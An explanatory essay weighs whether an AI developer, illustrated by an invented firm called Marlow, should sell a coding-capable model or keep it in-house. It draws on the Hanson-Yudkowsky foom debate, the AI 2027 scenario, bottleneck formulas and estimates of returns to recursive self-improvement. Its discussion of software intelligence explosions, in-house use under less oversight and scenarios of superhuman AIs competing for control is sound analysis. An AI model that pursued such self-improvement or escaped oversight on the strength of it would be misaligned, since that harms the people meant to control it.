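# Whether an AI developer should sell a coding-capable AI or keep it to improve its own systems

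## The decision and the options open to a developer

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train large AI models and make their money by selling access to them. Programming is one of the main things customers pay for. It is also a large part of the developers' own work, and models now do much of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years ago models could barely write a sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code at the big AI companies.

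A developer with a coding-capable AI can both sell it and use it for its own programming, much of which goes into making better AI. The developer therefore has to decide how much to sell, how much to keep for itself, and which to do first.

Marlow, an invented company, employs 1,000 technical staff and rents a fixed number of AI chips. This spring it finished training a coding-capable AI, a model that beats Marlow's own programmers at nearly every task and costs less than they do. Its nearest rival will probably have something as good in about four months. Marlow's directors must decide what to do with the model.

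### What Marlow has built

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, plus a program that runs them. Training sets the weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission, so a developer that wants to stay in control guards the file and sells only access to the model. Under metered access, the customer's software sends text to the developer's machines, which return the model's answer, and the customer pays by the amount of text. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. For example, it can write code, run it, read the error message and try again, for hours if necessary.

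A developer that sells metered access to its model keeps the weights private, but a rival can still collect the model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them, a practice known as distillation.

In-house use means a developer's use of its own model, mainly for AI research, the work of making better models. The literature often uses the term "internal deployment", which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Marlow's in-house use is a little broader, because Marlow may also sell the model.

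If in-house use goes well, it can lead to recursive self-improvement, a loop in which models help to build better models, which then help more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term only for the most advanced stage of that loop, in which an AI designs its own successor with no human help, and says the company had not reached that stage as of mid-2026.

The last term, the release gap, is the difference in time or capability between the best model a developer uses in-house and the best one the public can use. Acharya and Delaney, in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, give the example of OpenAI, which launched GPT-5 in August 2025 while holding back for months a model that was far stronger at mathematics. The gap can grow in capability without growing in time. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, points out that when progress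 speeds up, the same number of months covers a larger difference in capability.

### The options

The simplest option is to offer metered access to anyone who pays, which is how the leading developers have mostly sold their models so far. Marlow would earn money soon, including from uses its own staff would never have thought of, but its rivals could sign up too.

Marlow could instead sell only finished products that it builds with the model, such as an accounting package, so that buyers never deal with the model itself. *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, from the newsletter Big Technology, makes the commercial case for this, which it says depends on how long a lead the developer has. A developer with a long lead and at most one equal should sell the model at a high markup. When several developers are level, competition pushes model prices down and the profit moves to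 whoever has the best products. A developer with a narrow lead, which the newsletter says OpenAI and Anthropic have, may do best to hold back its best model and build products that competitors can't yet match. Doing so would probably wipe out the metered revenue.

The distinction between a product and a model is blurry. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is a product, but its users can give the model nearly any programming task and read most of its output. Whether Marlow can keep its model's abilities to itself depends on how much of the output a buyer can see and steer.

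Marlow could also sell the model only to selected customers, such as a few banks or a government agency that needs to repair old software. It would make fewer sales, but it would know who was using the model and for what.

Marlow could also sell a weaker version, such as a smaller, cheaper model or the full model with safeguards that make it refuse certain work. Patel suggests that public models might refuse advanced machine-learning research, so that foreign rivals could not use them to run their own self-improvement loop. This would let Marlow earn money from ordinary programming while keeping its research advantage.

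Some delay between training and release is unavoidable. Patel lists the work needed before a model can be released: filters against misuse, user interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud partners, legal and press work, and extra training in skills such as slide design that in-house research doesn't need. Marlow's researchers can use the model while this work is done. A deliberate delay just makes this period longer. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it.

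Marlow could also choose never to sell the model. Stix and colleagues think licence revenue may come to look small compared with the gain from in-house use, if a company can go from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Their forecast is about much stronger models than Marlow's, but it explains why a company might turn down immediate revenue.

These options leave open when in-house use begins. A developer can commit to a fixed waiting period after training before it uses the model to develop a more capable one. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days with each model that advances the frontier, though the wait applies only to research aimed at improving capabilities. The statistician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this wait hopelessly short. Patel would reverse the usual order by barring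 a model from helping to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days.

### Why the choice is not one or the other

Marlow can run one copy of its model for a customer and another for its own researchers at the same time, whereas a machine tool can be in only one factory. Neither use wears out the weights. The two uses still compete, because both draw on computing power, staff time, secrecy and lead time, and copying the model does not create more of these.

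Computing power is the most obvious case, because a chip that is serving a customer can't run an experiment at the same time. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, treats chips and talented staff as resources that a developer can move between automated AI research and serving customers or building applications. But a developer's total computing power isn't fixed. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. So Marlow can rent more chips if it has the money, and sales would help provide it. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes this as a flywheel, with revenue paying for computing power that keeps the growth going. A sale could therefore leave Marlow with more chips for research.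 That gets harder if the top developers come to hold most of the world's supply, which Epoch AI thinks could happen within a few years, because their growth would then depend more directly on how fast the world makes chips.

Staff time is harder to buy at short notice. Many of the engineers who build misuse filters and customer interfaces could have been improving the next model instead.

Selling a model also gives up some secrecy, which developers seem to value highly. METR, an organisation that assesses the capabilities and risks of AI systems, studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. In the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Selling a model reveals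 much less than that evidence would, but it still shows every competitor what is possible and gives them outputs to study.

Marlow's lead will run out whether it sells the model or keeps it. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. Marlow has about the same lead over its rival. If it keeps the model in-house for three months, it has one month left to sell something nobody else offers. If it sells from the first day, it gets all four months, but its researchers share the chips with customers throughout.

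### Programming and AI research

Marlow's model beats its programmers. It may not beat its researchers, and the value of in-house use turns largely on the difference.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Programming is mostly part of designing experiments. Running an experiment can be as simple as starting the code, but a large training run needs someone to watch for signs of failure and step in, and there is little data on how well AI does this. Current benchmarks mainly test software engineering, so Marlow's directors can learn very little from a top score about whether the model can pick a good idea.

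Anthropic has published results from a tightly specified research task and a looser one. In the first, a model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run faster, with the goal and the measure of success fixed in advance. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the code run about 52 times as fast; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. In the looser task, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance, while the agents closed 97%. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

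Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done next. A second model, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. Because the test included only moments when the researcher had made a mistake, it shows that models have improved but not that they generally choose better than researchers. Anthropic reports that large gaps remain in models' ability to choose goals.

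It also argues that this may matter less than it seems, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That seems to describe the daily work accurately. But if fixing things takes almost no effort, chips and good ideas become the bottleneck, and Chan and colleagues list shortages of computing power among the things that could dampen any acceleration. Marlow would be unwise to assume that a model that programs ten times faster will speed up its research by as much.

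The word "coding" also understates what Marlow has, because today's coding models are general models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), describes training in two stages, first on text at large and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and teaches the model to write code, solve science problems and behave as an assistant. Skill at repairing software is also very close to skill at breaking into it. Anthropic reports that in a defensive programme, Mythos Preview took only weeks to find more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software, of the kind that defenders can patch and attackers can exploit. Acharya and Delaney add that in-house models are the first to acquire abilities of this kind, including bioweapon design. Selling the model therefore gives customers a capable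 hacking tool unless safeguards hold, and using it in-house puts the same hacking ability next to Marlow's own code from the first day.

### How things stand in December 2026

The leading companies sell some coding-capable AI and keep some for their own use. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell coding agents, and Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, attribute Anthropic's growth past $65 billion in annualised revenue by August to coding and agent work. According to the sources of Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, both companies also have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and their staff disagree about whether to release them. Charts that Anthropic published on 4 December include three such models, from August, September and November. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*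 (2026), notes that the November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Big Technology reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has disavowed hoarding and told an interviewer that he wants the best models "in everyone's hands".

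### What the directors need to know

Marlow's directors can begin by asking why a company would keep a productive tool to itself when others would pay for it. The economist Robin Hanson raised this question before today's models existed, using the example of UberTool, an imaginary firm that uses its tools to improve its own tools. The answer for Marlow depends on how much its AI research would speed up if programming were cheap, and on whether measurements inside real AI companies support that estimate.

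The directors have to weigh this against what a sale would earn, which depends partly on how far the model replaces customers' programmers rather than just helping them. They must also decide how to divide the chips between customers and research, and judge how much a sale would help the rival four months behind. If an open sale would give away too much, they need to consider whether a delayed, restricted or weakened release would do better. They also need to compare the harm outsiders could do with the model with the harm that could come from using it in-house, where fewer people are watching. Finally, they have to find out which rules bind Marlow before it sells anything, including any that apply to a model it never releases.

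## Why a company might keep a productive tool to itself

Most firms that make a good tool sell it. A manufacturer can usually earn far more by selling its best lathe to other workshops than by keeping it for its own. Keeping Marlow's model off the market makes sense only if exclusive use is worth more than the sales. Robin Hanson's blog post "Fund UberTool?" (12 November 2008) discusses when that could be true of a tool. The post began a long argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both sides of the argument appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a sudden, local jump in a self-improving AI's ability.

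### The UberTool plan

Hanson starts with tools that help people make other tools. Sometimes these form a loop, in which tool A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. If the loop is short and each tool helps the next a lot, the whole set can get better very quickly.

UberTool Corp believes it has found such a set of tools, and asks a venture capitalist for millions to fund a burst of mutual improvement among them. It may sell some minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements to itself and works on tools that make its own tool developers more productive. It stays closed until its costs are so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. With a payoff that large, even a tiny chance of success might justify the investment, and Hanson asks what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had one.

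The plan depends on at least six premises:

- The tools speed up the work of improving the tools. Speeding up other work, such as accounting, doesn't keep the loop going.
- The loop doesn't run down. Hanson says that such bursts usually end quickly, and he counts at most three in history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.
- UberTool's own staff can make most of the improvements. Anything the firm has to buy or learn from outsiders gets better only as fast as the outsiders improve it.
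- Nobody copies the tools, or invents something as good, before UberTool is ready.
- The investors keep paying. Minor patents won't fund years of development.
- Better tools lead to lower costs in industries where UberTool has no experience.

Marlow only needs to gain a lead worth more than the sales it gives up, rather than dominate most industries. That makes the last premise much easier to meet, but the other five must still hold.

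Yudkowsky replied that UberTool would need an innovation at least as large as farming, and preferably larger. He also said he would be "highly skeptical" of an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flows and return on investment, because people who believed in such a tool wouldn't act that way. This is a reasonable test of a firm that needs little money, and Yudkowsky was thinking of something like "a brain in a box in a basement". But Marlow has to rent a great many chips, so its directors would have to talk to investors about returns whatever they believed about the tool.

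### Engelbart's team

Hanson tested the plan against the real case of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for human thought. Engelbart led a skilled team for years, and in 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Hanson knows of nobody who came closer to carrying out an UberTool plan. Engelbart had chosen the most powerful invention of his century, knew in detail what the tools would look like, and had his team use its tools to make better ones.

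Engelbart's team never pulled far ahead of anyone. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools don't seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubts that the team would have done much better even if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and seen modern software. He argues that most tools need a few key insights plus "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community" of builders and users.

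A firm that keeps its tool to itself loses access to most of that community. Paying customers might discover that Marlow's model mishandles old banking code or stops too early on long jobs, problems its 1,000 staff might never run into.

Engelbart's failure is decent evidence that a small team can have good tools, a head start and a way to use its tools to improve them, and still not speed up its progress. It is weaker evidence about keeping tools secret, since Engelbart demonstrated his work in public and, as Yudkowsky points out, wasn't trying to beat the world with a small group.

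### Why an AI might be different

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed as UberTool, but for a different reason, which was that Engelbart's tools helped with the visible part of intellectual work and not the hard part. A writer with better tools still has to think of good arguments. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the effort of writing goes into struggling with the typewriter, an expected improvement of 20% would become 2%.

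A firm that keeps a productive tool to itself speeds up only its own work. If that work creates just 1% of the progress the firm uses, a 50% improvement speeds up its total progress by 0.5%. Yudkowsky also imagines a boost of 50% that leads to a further 10% and then a further 1%. Those gains multiply to about 67% before the process stops, which isn't enough to beat a world with a thousand times as many brains. Since the tool would give the firm only a modest boost, Yudkowsky thinks the firm may as well sell it to everyone and make a profit.

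Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that modern computers had made office workers only 10% more productive since the 1950s. Yudkowsky answered that office work was irrelevant. He compared Engelbart's tools to a compiler, a program that turns code into machine instructions. Running a compiler on its own code may make it 50% faster, but only once, because a faster compiler is no better at finding further improvements.

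Yudkowsky called the missing factor "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term, and saw no reason why AIs should build on their own gains more than human tool teams do. Yudkowsky later explained it using the chip maker Intel. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, the usual 18 months between generations of chips might become 19. If the engineers were software running on Intel's chips, a faster chip would speed up all their thinking, including their thinking about the next chip. He put the difference into growth equations, which Hanson found unpersuasive because they left out most of what slows growth down.

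An AI that does research is both the tool and the worker. It could also supply many of Hanson's small insights, since a developer can run thousands of copies and have them test each other's work. This is the best reason to think that Marlow's position differs from Engelbart's. But programming is the only thing Marlow's model is certainly good at. If the bottleneck in AI research is choosing which experiments to run, automating the programming will help much less than it seems to.

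### Trading improvements or withholding them

Even a firm with a strong self-improvement loop could share what it learns. In a later post, Yudkowsky imagines a race to run human minds on computers, in which one team gets a day ahead. That team could publish its methods and let everyone else join in, but it would have to trust that no partner was keeping a method secret, since a small secret advantage might grow very large within hours.

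Hanson thought this reasoning was dangerous because it can be self-fulfilling. If each firm expects the others to treat a technology as a war, each will refuse to share it. He preferred that firms seek profits for their shareholders and accept depending on one another. They could also exchange information or buy shares in each other, so that every firm gains when one wins.

Yudkowsky replied that it depends on the technology. With some technologies, no firm gets far ahead even if nobody shares. With others, a firm that hoards will come to dominate, but sharing prevents this. He thought AI was a third kind, in which one project can make a discovery and get far ahead of the others even after years of sharing. Part of his reason was that the AI programs of 2008 were too different from one another to use what the others had learned, so improvements would stay with the AI that made them.

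Hanson expected commercial AI developers to settle on common standards, as software companies usually do, and then build on each other's work. In his closing post, he traced the disagreement to whether progress comes from a few deep insights about design, which could put one project far ahead, or from a slow build-up of useful content, which would tend to lift the whole industry. He calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's power, would multiply it by about a million, and he thought even that was far too little to take over the world.

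### When keeping beats selling

In an early post, Hanson listed factors that make the best firm in a product race much better than its competitors. Though he wasn't advising on sales, the list is also useful for deciding whether to sell a tool, because a tool is worth keeping if exclusive use of it can produce a large lead.

Cumulative advantage matters most. Marlow can use the model for research while selling it, so withholding it gains only the extra speed from not sharing chips with customers. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model makes research 30% faster if Marlow shares its chips with customers and 50% faster if research gets every chip. After three months, Marlow has made 3.9 months of progress if it shares the chips and 4.5 if it doesn't. Withholding the model therefore gives up three months of sales for about 18 days of extra progress at the old pace. That is a poor trade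 unless the 18 days grow as each model arrives sooner and speeds up work on the next. Yudkowsky's recursivity is about how fast that growth happens.

Leaks reduce the value of keeping a tool private. Hanson thinks farming and industry produced less lopsided winners than earlier transitions did because information leaked much more easily by then. If Marlow's methods will reach its rival within weeks through staff who change jobs, refusing to sell gives up revenue and protects very little. Keeping the tool makes more sense if selling it would be the main leak, for instance through distillation. A single big idea can give a firm a long lead, but an employee can pass it on in one conversation. Thousands of small fixes are hard for a departing employee to pass on.

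The best firm's lead over the second best is usually smaller when there are more competitors. Marlow has one close rival. If it had five, one of them would probably match Marlow's model sooner, and Marlow would have less time to benefit from exclusive use.

Dependence on suppliers also favours selling. When firms need inputs from one another, some of the winner's gains go to its suppliers. Yudkowsky accepted a version of this point, saying that UberTool can't improve the hardware or lower the price of the electricity it buys from others. Marlow rents its chips, and better code from its model won't make the chip factories produce more. Unless it has enough cash for several years, it also has to sell something to pay the rent.

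Marlow should lean towards keeping the tool to itself if each model greatly speeds up work on the next, its secrets don't leak, its rivals are few and well behind, and it can pay for chips without selling the tool. Its four-month lead and rented chips both count against keeping it.

### The plan in *AI 2027*

The best-known modern version of the plan is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher. In the scenario, an invented company called OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. It concentrates on AIs that can speed up AI research, and uses each one in-house first.

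| Model | In-house use | Sale | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | From late 2025 | Early 2026 | 1.5 times normal, later 2 |
| Agent-2 | From January 2027 | None | 3 times |
| Agent-3 | From March 2027 | Only a smaller version, in July 2027 | 4 times, then 10 by June |
| Agent-4 | From September 2027 | Not on sale that month | 50 times |

A speed of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. AI 2027 estimates that better algorithms account for about half of normal AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, whose growth doesn't speed up. So in June 2027, when algorithmic progress is ten times as fast, overall progress is only about five times as fast.

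In AI 2027, OpenBrain sells models roughly equivalent to what customers could soon get elsewhere and keeps its more advanced ones. It releases Agent-1 after competitors' public models have matched Agent-1's predecessor. In July 2027, trailing companies release models that come close to what OpenBrain had in January, and OpenBrain responds with Agent-3-mini, which is less capable than Agent-3 and ten times cheaper. OpenBrain says it withholds Agent-2 because the model is dangerous, but AI 2027 puts "responsibly" in quotation marks when describing the decision and adds that the company wants to focus on its own research.

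*AI 2027* also contains an answer to Hanson's point about the large community of builders. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress is only four times as fast, though, because the company still needs good research judgement and time on its chips. Copies can replace outside builders more easily than outside users, who bring problems that OpenBrain wouldn't have thought of.

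OpenBrain also still depends on its suppliers. When Agent-4 arrives, the biggest constraint on research is a shortage of computing power for experiments. Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027, although OpenBrain has never sold access to it, and by August the leading Chinese company is only two months behind. Marlow could refuse every customer and still lose its lead if its security was poor.

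In a variant of the story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a competitor called NeuroMorph quickly copies the advance behind Agent-3 and uses its own improved model in-house. If both companies withhold their models, they lose sales without gaining much advantage over each other.

### What had happened by late 2026

The big AI companies now use their models to build better ones, as both accounts describe. *AI 2027* also correctly predicted that developers would use their best models in-house first and sell weaker ones, as OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly do.

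UberTool's business plan has held up badly, because access to such tools turned out to be the main product and the revenue helps to pay for the next model. Even *AI 2027* seems to have underestimated the value of sales. It gives OpenBrain revenue of $35 billion for 2026, while Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by August. An annualised figure isn't a full year's income, but the gap is large, and it makes keeping a model off the market more expensive than the scenario implied.

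No company has pulled far ahead of the others. Two companies that each hold back a stronger model look more like the NeuroMorph variant than a single leader, and open-weight models are only months behind. This supports Hanson's view that leaks and shared methods keep competitors close together. Distillation has also shown that what one AI learns can be useful to a differently built one, whereas Yudkowsky expected it to be nearly useless.

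Hanson also made a large mistake when he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture. Today's models begin by learning from huge amounts of text. This weakens his case for a slow, industry-wide build-up of content, because a single developer with enough chips can absorb much of the existing content at once.

The sudden jump hasn't happened. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky as expecting it to take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He also said in the debate that a jump lasting two years would still support his main argument, so the past year's progress doesn't settle whether that argument is right.

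Most of the dramatic events in *AI 2027* are still in the future, since OpenBrain doesn't withhold Agent-2 until January 2027. Its authors have also become more cautious about the dates. In July 2025 they made their median forecast for a superhuman programmer a year and a half later, and that November they explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level general AI, with medians somewhat later. Marlow's directors can already check one of the scenario's claims, that by the end of 2026 a model like theirs would double the pace of algorithmic progress.

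## Estimating how much cheap programming speeds up AI research

Whether Marlow's model could double the pace of research depends largely on how much of their week the researchers spend programming. If it's less than half, even a perfect programming model can't double their pace unless they also change how they work.

### The bottleneck formula

Let p be the share of research time that goes into programming, and let s be how many times faster programming becomes. The rest of the work takes as long as before. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − p) for the other work plus p/s for the programming, so:

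speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program will run when only part of it can run on many processors at once.

Suppose Marlow's researchers spend 40% of their time programming and the model makes that part ten times faster. A ten-week project contains four weeks of programming, which shrink to 0.4 weeks, and six weeks of other work, which don't shrink. The project now takes 6.4 weeks, a speed-up of about 1.6. Even if programming took no time, the project would still take six weeks, a speed-up of about 1.7, so Marlow would gain very little from a model that programmed even faster. If programming were 90% of the work, the same tenfold improvement would cut the project to 1.9 weeks, a speed-up of about 5.3.

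To double its pace with a tenfold improvement, Marlow would need a p of about 56%. Its directors can get a rough idea of s from benchmarks, but they have to measure p within the company. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a similar effort at Anthropic, which sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by staff time and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic published only the totals, so Marlow would have to do its own count. It should exclude from p any time that staff spend reading and correcting the model's code, since the model doesn't shorten that.

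### Why the real gain may be larger or smaller

The formula assumes that every project needs a fixed mix of programming and other work. When code takes little effort to produce, researchers can change the mix. They might build a simulator to settle a question they would once have argued about, or write ten versions of an experiment instead of meeting to choose one.

Economists describe this flexibility with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0 the mix is fixed, and higher values mean that one kind of work can more easily replace another. If researchers can move freely between tasks, the formula becomes:

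speed-up = ((1 − p) + p × s^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1))

Setting σ to 0 gives back the original. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of automation, and considers a range from 0 to 0.83. With p at 40%, Marlow's speed-up would be:

| σ | Programming ten times faster | Programming free and instant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.61 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.3 | 20 |

Flexibility raises the gain from a tenfold improvement by less than half. The effect is very large only if programming is close to free, and Marlow still has to pay for the chips that run the model. The values of σ are also weak evidence about AI research, because they come mostly from studies of how machines replace labour across the whole economy.

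The formula can also overestimate the speed-up, because experiments have to wait for chips. Suppose staff spend five of the ten weeks waiting for training runs to finish and 40% of the other five programming. Programming then takes two of the ten weeks, so making it ten times faster cuts the project to 8.2 weeks, a speed-up of only 1.2 times. Researchers can do other work while they wait, but this stops helping once the chips are fully booked, because any extra experiments they write just join the queue.

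### When each improvement speeds up the next

So far the gain happens once. In recursive self-improvement, it happens again with each new model.

Let A stand for software quality, meaning how much useful work a fixed number of chips can do. Let E stand for research effort. Suppose that A grows at this proportional rate:

growth rate of A = E^a × A^(−b)

The number a measures how much extra effort helps. If a is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The value of a is usually below 1 because researchers repeat each other's work. The number b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For example, developers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once, and then they have to look for improvements that are harder to find.

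Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If the software becomes twice as good, the same chips do twice as much research, so E is proportional to A. With units chosen so that E equals A:

growth rate of A = A^a × A^(−b) = A^(a − b)

Growth speeds up as the software improves if the ratio r = a/b is above 1, and slows down if it is below 1. Roughly, r is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research ever done doubles once. When r is above 1, growth speeds up because each round of research improves the software enough to do more research than the next round requires.

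Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(a − b), so the next doubling takes 2^(b − a) times as long. If a = 1 and b = 0.5, then r = 2. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next four take 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months. The infinite series of doublings adds up to 41 months, at which point A would be infinite. The acceleration has to stop before then, if only because further improvements become scarce. Davidson and Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, include such a limit in their model of what they call a software intelligence explosion.

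If a = 0.5 and b = 1, then r = 0.5. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next four take 17, 24, 34 and 48 months. The software keeps improving, but each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before.

If r is slightly above 1, the explosion is very slow. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, ten doublings would take seven and a half years.

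The assumption behind all of this doesn't hold for Marlow's model, because people still do much of the research. If the model only programs, and p stays at 40% with a fixed mix of work, research effort can't exceed 1.7 times its old level, however good the programming gets. For the loop to continue, each new model has to take over more of the researchers' other tasks.

### Measuring algorithmic progress and r

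We can estimate r from a historical period in which software improved at a steady rate. Over such a period, rising research effort must have just offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas, so r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. Davidson (2026) describes this as a common method in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*

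Neither growth rate is well known. Researchers usually measure software quality by how much computing power it takes to reach a given level of performance, and call improvements in it algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes estimates of a threefold improvement per year for the first stage of training, and of 3.5-fold and tenfold for the whole process. Tadepalli prefers to measure the cost of running a model, because that determines how many AI researchers a company can afford to run. The cost of running open-weight models with a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell about 3.2-fold per year, after adjusting for better hardware.

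Part of this progress comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each year. Better data cut the computing power needed by a factor of 12, and better methods by a factor of 3.7. The experiments were tiny by commercial standards, but they suggest that Marlow could greatly improve its training code and still miss the larger source of gains. Filtering text is partly a programming job, so the model would also help somewhat with improving the data.

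Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and outsiders had typically guessed too high. If larger training runs explain less of recent progress than outsiders thought, ideas and data must explain more. That makes keeping the AI in-house look more valuable, since finding better algorithms is the part of the work that an AI could do as a researcher.

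The usual measure of research effort is staff numbers, which at OpenAI have grown about 2.3-fold per year. Tadepalli combines several sources to estimate that efficiency improves 2.5-fold per year while effort grows 2.4-fold, which makes r about 1.07. The table compares this with other published estimates that Tadepalli collects.

| Software studied | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
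| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Language models, mainly running costs | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, separate estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

The estimate of 1.2 comes from Davidson and Houlden. Only the last range lies entirely above 1. Most of the central estimates exceed 1, which is a reason to take the loop seriously, but a company couldn't base its plans on any of them.

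Tadepalli also relaxes the assumption that AI does all the research, by separating the share of research tasks that AI can perform from the amount of work a chip gets done on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough. If AI only gets more efficient at programming, the tasks that people still do will hold research back, while learning new tasks without becoming more efficient leaves the same chips with more work to cover. The ratio for task coverage is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, and the ratio for efficiency is the 1.07 in the table. When Tadepalli varied the uncertain inputs at random, both conditions held in 49% of the draws, a figure Tadepalli warns against reading as a probability.

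The figure for task coverage relies on METR's time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If that held at Marlow, the automated share would rise from 40% to 76% after one doubling and to 90% after two, less than nine months from now. With s still at ten, the speed-up would rise from 1.6 to more than 5. This seems too quick, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite end, whereas much of what Marlow's researchers do is decide what to work on.

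Cunningham and colleagues use a different method and get a less favourable answer. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. By their rough calculation, developers need about 15% more algorithmic efficiency to gain one point, so each point has to raise research productivity by at least 15% to keep the loop going. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that a model from around the same time as Opus 4.8 made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the 15% threshold would have taken a more than ninefold gain.

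Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions. But they expect the return per point to rise, because recent models help researchers far more than early ones did. An average since early 2025 could therefore miss a threshold that the newest models have already crossed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the speed-up already visible at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The value of r is meant to indicate whether the speed-up compounds.

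### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop

AI systems that do research need chips both to run on and to test their ideas by training models. If testing is the slow part, adding more of these systems mostly increases the number of ideas waiting to be tested.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, argues against a loop driven by software alone. Erdil and Barnett think such a loop would be about as likely as not if research effort were the only input. But of the fields they looked at, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest software progress, each around three- to fourfold per year, which suggests that the experiments matter. They point out that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing is about 0.7. A value that low in AI research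 would end the loop before efficiency had improved tenfold.

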